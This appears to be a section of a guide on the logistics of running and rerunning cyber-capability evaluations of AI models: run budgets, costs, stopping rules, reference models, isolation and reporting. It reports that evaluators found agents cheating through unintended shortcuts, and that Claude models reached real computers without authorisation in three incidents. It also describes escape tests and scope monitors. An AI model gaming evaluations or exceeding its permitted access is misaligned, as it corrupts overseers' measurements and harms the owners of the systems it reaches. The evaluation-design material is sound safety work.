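In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in a month and nearly sixfold in a year. Ten runs are far too few to detect an average month's gain, but progress is uneven, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. An evaluator therefore needs to test every important version, though not always with a full campaign.

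### What calls for a rerun

A new checkpoint of the same model can be as strong a reason for a rerun as a new model. After AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint that completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. AISI remarked that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change its estimates without a new release. Readers of a report that names only "Mythos Preview" would not know which checkpoint's result applies.

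Changes to the test can also move the score. AISI says its simple agent program understates what models can do, so a better program could raise the success rate of an unchanged model. It also expects performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. Repairs can lower the score by closing an unintended shortcut, such as the one through Zero Energy's router. Such repairs may be needed often, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

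| What changed | What to run again | Use of the old results |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The new model | Comparable if everything else stayed the same |
| New checkpoint | The new checkpoint, reported separately | Comparable, but not to be pooled with the new ones |
| Agent program | Every model in the comparison | Valid only for the old program |
| Larger token budget | Any model in a claim about the larger budget | Comparable at the old budget, which the new logs also cover |
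| Repaired range | Every model whose runs could have met the fault | Valid only for the unrepaired range |

After a repair, repeating every run is safer than repeating only those in which the agent used the shortcut. Keeping the old runs without the shortcut can bias the result, because they may differ in other ways, for example by having failed early.

### How many runs fit into a test window

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator five days with a new model, and the evaluator has two copies of a virtual machine range. In those 120 hours, each copy can complete 15 runs of 8 hours, for a total of 30 runs, ignoring resets. That is enough for a report based on ten runs, but not for the 42 runs per model needed to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one. With ten copies, the evaluator could complete 150 runs in the same time.

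Fifteen 8-hour runs fill the five days exactly, so with any reset time the last run won't fit. The other 14 take 112 hours, so each reset can take up to 34 minutes before another run has to be dropped.

The evaluator also needs part of the window for writing the report and for other tests. Ghanem said AISI wants to leave time for experts to try out a new model by hand, because they may think of things that no automatic test covers.

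| Use of the five days | Runs with 2 copies | Runs with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night, no resets | 30 | 150 |
| Day and night, half an hour to start and check each copy | 28 | 140 |
| The same, with the first day for security tests and the last for the report | 16 | 80 |
| One run per copy each working day, while staff are present | 10 | 50 |

In the last case, two copies produce exactly ten runs, and a single infrastructure failure leaves the report one short.

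Several models can also be released at once. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, on 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator with two copies and five days to test all three would have time for 28 runs, or nine per model with one left over.

### What a year of reruns costs

The fuller budget given earlier was $2,296 for ten trials at the Opus token price and $1,290 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's. The table extends that budget to a year with 12 model versions. It assumes ten copies of the range and one person, paid $100 an hour, who watches up to ten trials at once.

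| Plan | Runs in the year | Cost at the Opus price | Cost at the DeepSeek price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of every version | 120 | $27,600 | $15,500 |
| 42 runs of every version | 504 | $123,400 | $72,700 |
| 5 runs of every version, and 37 more of four of them | 208 | $53,500 | $32,600 |

At the DeepSeek price, monitoring by people makes up two thirds of the second plan's cost. A program that let one person follow twenty trials would reduce that plan's cost, whereas cheaper servers would hardly change it.

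Twelve five-day windows total 60 days, so a server used only for them would be idle for five sixths of the year. At the prices in the previous sections, 60 days of use a year is too little to justify buying a server or signing a one-year commitment.

Replacing the range may cost more than all the reruns. A model first completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and by the summer the best models were completing it in most of their runs, which left little room to measure further improvement. Building a successor on the scale of Zero Energy would take an assumed $160,000 of labour, nearly six times the cost of ten runs of each of the 12 versions. An evaluator who expects a range to last a year should budget for its replacement along with the reruns.

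### Spending fewer runs on each version

#### A fixed subset of tasks

AISI has 96 short security tasks, but it used 70 of them in its comparison of open-weight and closed models so that it could make historical comparisons. Of these, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. At five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, leaving out the other 26 saves at most 325 million tokens per model, or about $276 at the Opus price. This saving is small, and the larger benefit is that AISI can compare a new model with old ones without running the old ones again.

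For the same reason, AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates trends, even though it knows the limit is low. But a fixed test eventually becomes too easy. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt despite the limit, so those tasks could no longer show how much better the next model was. Evaluators can add harder tasks before the old ones stop distinguishing between models, and run both sets for a few versions so that the two series of results overlap.

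#### A selective round

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on only a selection of evaluations because of how the model was hosted. Apart from the ten runs on "The Last Ones", they based their overall estimate of its abilities on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about flaws in a browser component. They published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release.

The smaller set gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models and covered a narrower range of skills, but it was enough to place the model roughly. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It achieved the most serious result on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. With a gap that large, a full suite would probably not have changed the main conclusion, though it might have if two models had been close.

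#### Stored baselines

Reusing old results halves the work of a comparison, but Pilditch (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Stop* that a meaningful comparison often requires testing the older models again under identical conditions. Even under identical conditions, a small baseline limits what new runs can show. Suppose the old model has a true success rate of 30% and ten recorded runs. If the new model's rate were known to be exactly 60%, an exact test would find the ten old runs significantly different from it only 38% of the time, and running the new model more times would not raise that figure.

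An evaluator who expects to compare many later versions with one old model should therefore run a large baseline of the old model once. The evaluator can reuse a baseline of forty-two runs in every later comparison, as long as the set-up stays the same.

#### A small first round

Evaluators can also run a few trials of each version and continue only if the results justify it. For example, they might run five trials and go on to 42 if at least two reach the end of the range.

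| True success rate | Chance of continuing | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 8 |
| 30% | 47% | 22 |
| 60% | 91% | 39 |

If the older model completes 30% of its runs, this rule roughly halves the trials spent on a version that is no better, and it wrongly drops 9% of versions that complete 60%. It also slightly inflates the measured success rate of versions that pass the first round. A version with a true rate of 30% that passes averages 32% over its 42 trials, because it passes only if it does well enough in the early ones.

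The rule works for comparing success rates but not for deciding whether a model can complete the range at all, because five failures are far too few to show that it can't.

Inspect can apply such a rule automatically. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a hook that receives each finished sample's score and lets the evaluator's code cancel samples that have not started. The code can give a reason for each cancellation, which helps a later reader tell a planned stop from a crash.

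#### Programs that decide when to stop

AISI has also published optstop, a package for Inspect. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents it as a response to evaluations that take longer while release cycles leave less time to run them. The package tracks the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and stops sampling a task or group of tasks once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop just before a rare success.

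Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten repeats. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each, changing scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The tests required an interval no more than 5 points wide. On a single range with a success rate near 50%, reaching that precision would take about 1,900 runs, so the width rule would never end a ten-run campaign early. The package is more useful for a suite of short tasks. Evaluators can first run it in what AISI calls shadow mode, which runs every planned trial and only reports which ones the package would have skipped.

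*EarlyEval* (2026) describes how to save tokens within a run by predicting the outcome before the agent finishes, mainly from signs in the agent's behaviour. Its evidence comes from more than 21,000 runs with known outcomes on three benchmarks of software, command-line and tool tasks. A range with ten long runs per model provides much less data to learn from, and a new model may succeed by a route that looked hopeless for older ones. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, although its runs reached step 17 on average, and a predictor that ended unpromising runs could have stopped that run before it succeeded.

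### Keeping old results comparable

Routine events can accidentally end a series of comparable results. An engineer may rebuild the disk images, sometimes because the evaluation licences have expired, and the installers then fetch newer software. The cloud provider may replace a server type, so the evaluator has to measure again how many copies can safely run on one server. A developer may withdraw an old model, or keep its name but change the software behind it.

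To prevent the first problem, the evaluator stores a complete, frozen set of disk images and starts every campaign from copies of it. Each image has a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The Windows hosts need full licences because evaluation copies would expire, even in a frozen image. At the rate used earlier, storing the disks of 20 hosts costs about $1,200 a year, about as much as five runs at the Opus price in the yearly budget.

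A frozen range can still become easier because researchers keep publishing weaknesses in old software. A model trained next year may know about flaws that nobody had described when the builders made the images, some of which a real company would have patched. A rising success rate may therefore reflect both greater skill and newer knowledge, and transcripts can show which weaknesses the agents used. An evaluator who wants to describe current networks also needs an updated range, with its results tracked separately.

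#### Rerunning a reference model

Evaluators can rerun the same earlier model with each new version to check whether anything besides the model has changed. If the earlier model's results stay the same, the stored baselines are probably still usable. If they shift, the set-up is the cause.

Open-weight models make the best references because, as AISI notes, providers can't change or withdraw them. The evaluator needs to keep both the weights and the software that runs the model. The model must also get far enough through the range to test most of it. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 on "The Last Ones", so it would reveal little about the last 20 steps. Kimi K3, which its developer scheduled for open release in July 2026, averaged step 17 and would cover more.

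A few reference runs can detect only large changes. If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 steps, comparing ten old runs with ten new ones can reliably detect a shift of about 10 steps. With only three new runs, the smallest reliably detectable shift is about 15 steps. Smaller faults in the range are easier to find with the fixed script described in the section on packing. Reference runs test what the script doesn't touch, such as the agent program and the software that serves the model. Running GLM-5.2 three times alongside each of 12 new versions would cost about $3,700 a year, if there are spare copies and the person already on duty can also watch these runs.

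### Isolation failures and access to models

In the summer of 2026, security problems stopped some evaluations. Anthropic reviewed its past tests together with Irregular and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents. A misconfigured test environment run by a third party had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, and announced on 31 August that it had resumed them. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident of its own and resumed most activity around 1 October.

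A pause of several weeks is longer than many test windows. If a model is released during the pause, an outside evaluator may be unable to report on it before the release, however many servers are available.

#### What tighter isolation adds

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

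- Before every evaluation, they verify that the environment has no connection except to the model, unless the test requires internet access and Anthropic has agreed to it.
- They have the model look for a way out of the environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- They confirm that the task is solvable, since an agent facing a dead target may look for other ways to succeed.
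- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and ends the run if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

Anthropic gives no cost for these steps, but an 8-hour escape test would cost roughly $910 at the earlier prices: $85 for tokens, $25 for the network and $800 for the supervisor. Repeating it for 12 versions would add about $10,900 a year, or 40% of the budget for ten runs of each version. If the test and its review take the first day of a five-day window, the evaluator loses 6 of 28 runs with two copies and 30 of 140 with ten.

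The monitor also affects the results. If it wrongly ends one run in twenty, a ten-run campaign has a 40% chance of losing at least one run. An agent that explores aggressively is more likely to set it off and may also be more likely to succeed, so discarding those runs could lower the measured success rate. The new prompts and restrictions can change behaviour too. AISI had given agents internet access in the evaluation that went wrong, to match the tools an attacker would have. Results with and without internet access belong in separate series.

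US agencies published further voluntary practices on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, checks on monitors and shutdown mechanisms before agents restart, and senior leadership approval before evaluations begin or resume. A new network for each run adds little to an 8-hour trial. Approval may take days, so it is worth obtaining before the window opens.

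#### When developers withhold a model

Access can also depend on politics. ITPro cites Politico reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI's director confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to another model, Mythos 5.1. In October, a British minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

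An evaluator can't space reruns for 12 versions evenly through the year under these conditions. It makes more sense to keep a checked set of images and an agreed plan ready, and to rent servers once access is certain.

### What a report should state

A later discovery can make a finished campaign doubtful. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests asking evaluators whether they could tell, three months later, which runs had used a faulty configuration. The commentary puts Anthropic's review at more than 141,000 runs, a search that would be hopeless without records of each one. The published report can be much shorter than those records, but it needs enough detail for others to judge the result or repeat the campaign:

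- The model's exact version or checkpoint, the dates of the runs, and whether the developer had switched off any safeguards.
- The version of the agent program, the full prompt, the agent's tools, any internet access, and the rule by which a monitor could end a run.
- The substrate: containers or virtual machines, the hypervisor, whether it ran on a whole server or under nested virtualization, and any security feature that the evaluators had to switch off.
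- The version of the range, with checksums of its images and a list of repairs since the last report.
- The number of hosts and the size of each one, including its processors, reserved memory and memory limit.
- The type of server, the number of copies on each, and the test that showed this density to be safe.
- The reset method (new copies, disk snapshots or snapshots with memory), the typical time to get ready, and the checks before each run.
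- The token budget and time limit, whether the agent knew them, and how the program condensed long transcripts.
- The number of runs planned, started, discarded and replaced, with the reason for each discarded run and the rule for stopping.
- The definition of success, the number of completions with an interval, and the last step and token count of every run.
- Which comparison results are new and which are stored, when the stored ones date from, and how the reference model performed both times.
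- The cost of tokens, servers, licences and staff as separate figures, including discarded runs, with the date of the prices and the share of tokens charged as cached input.
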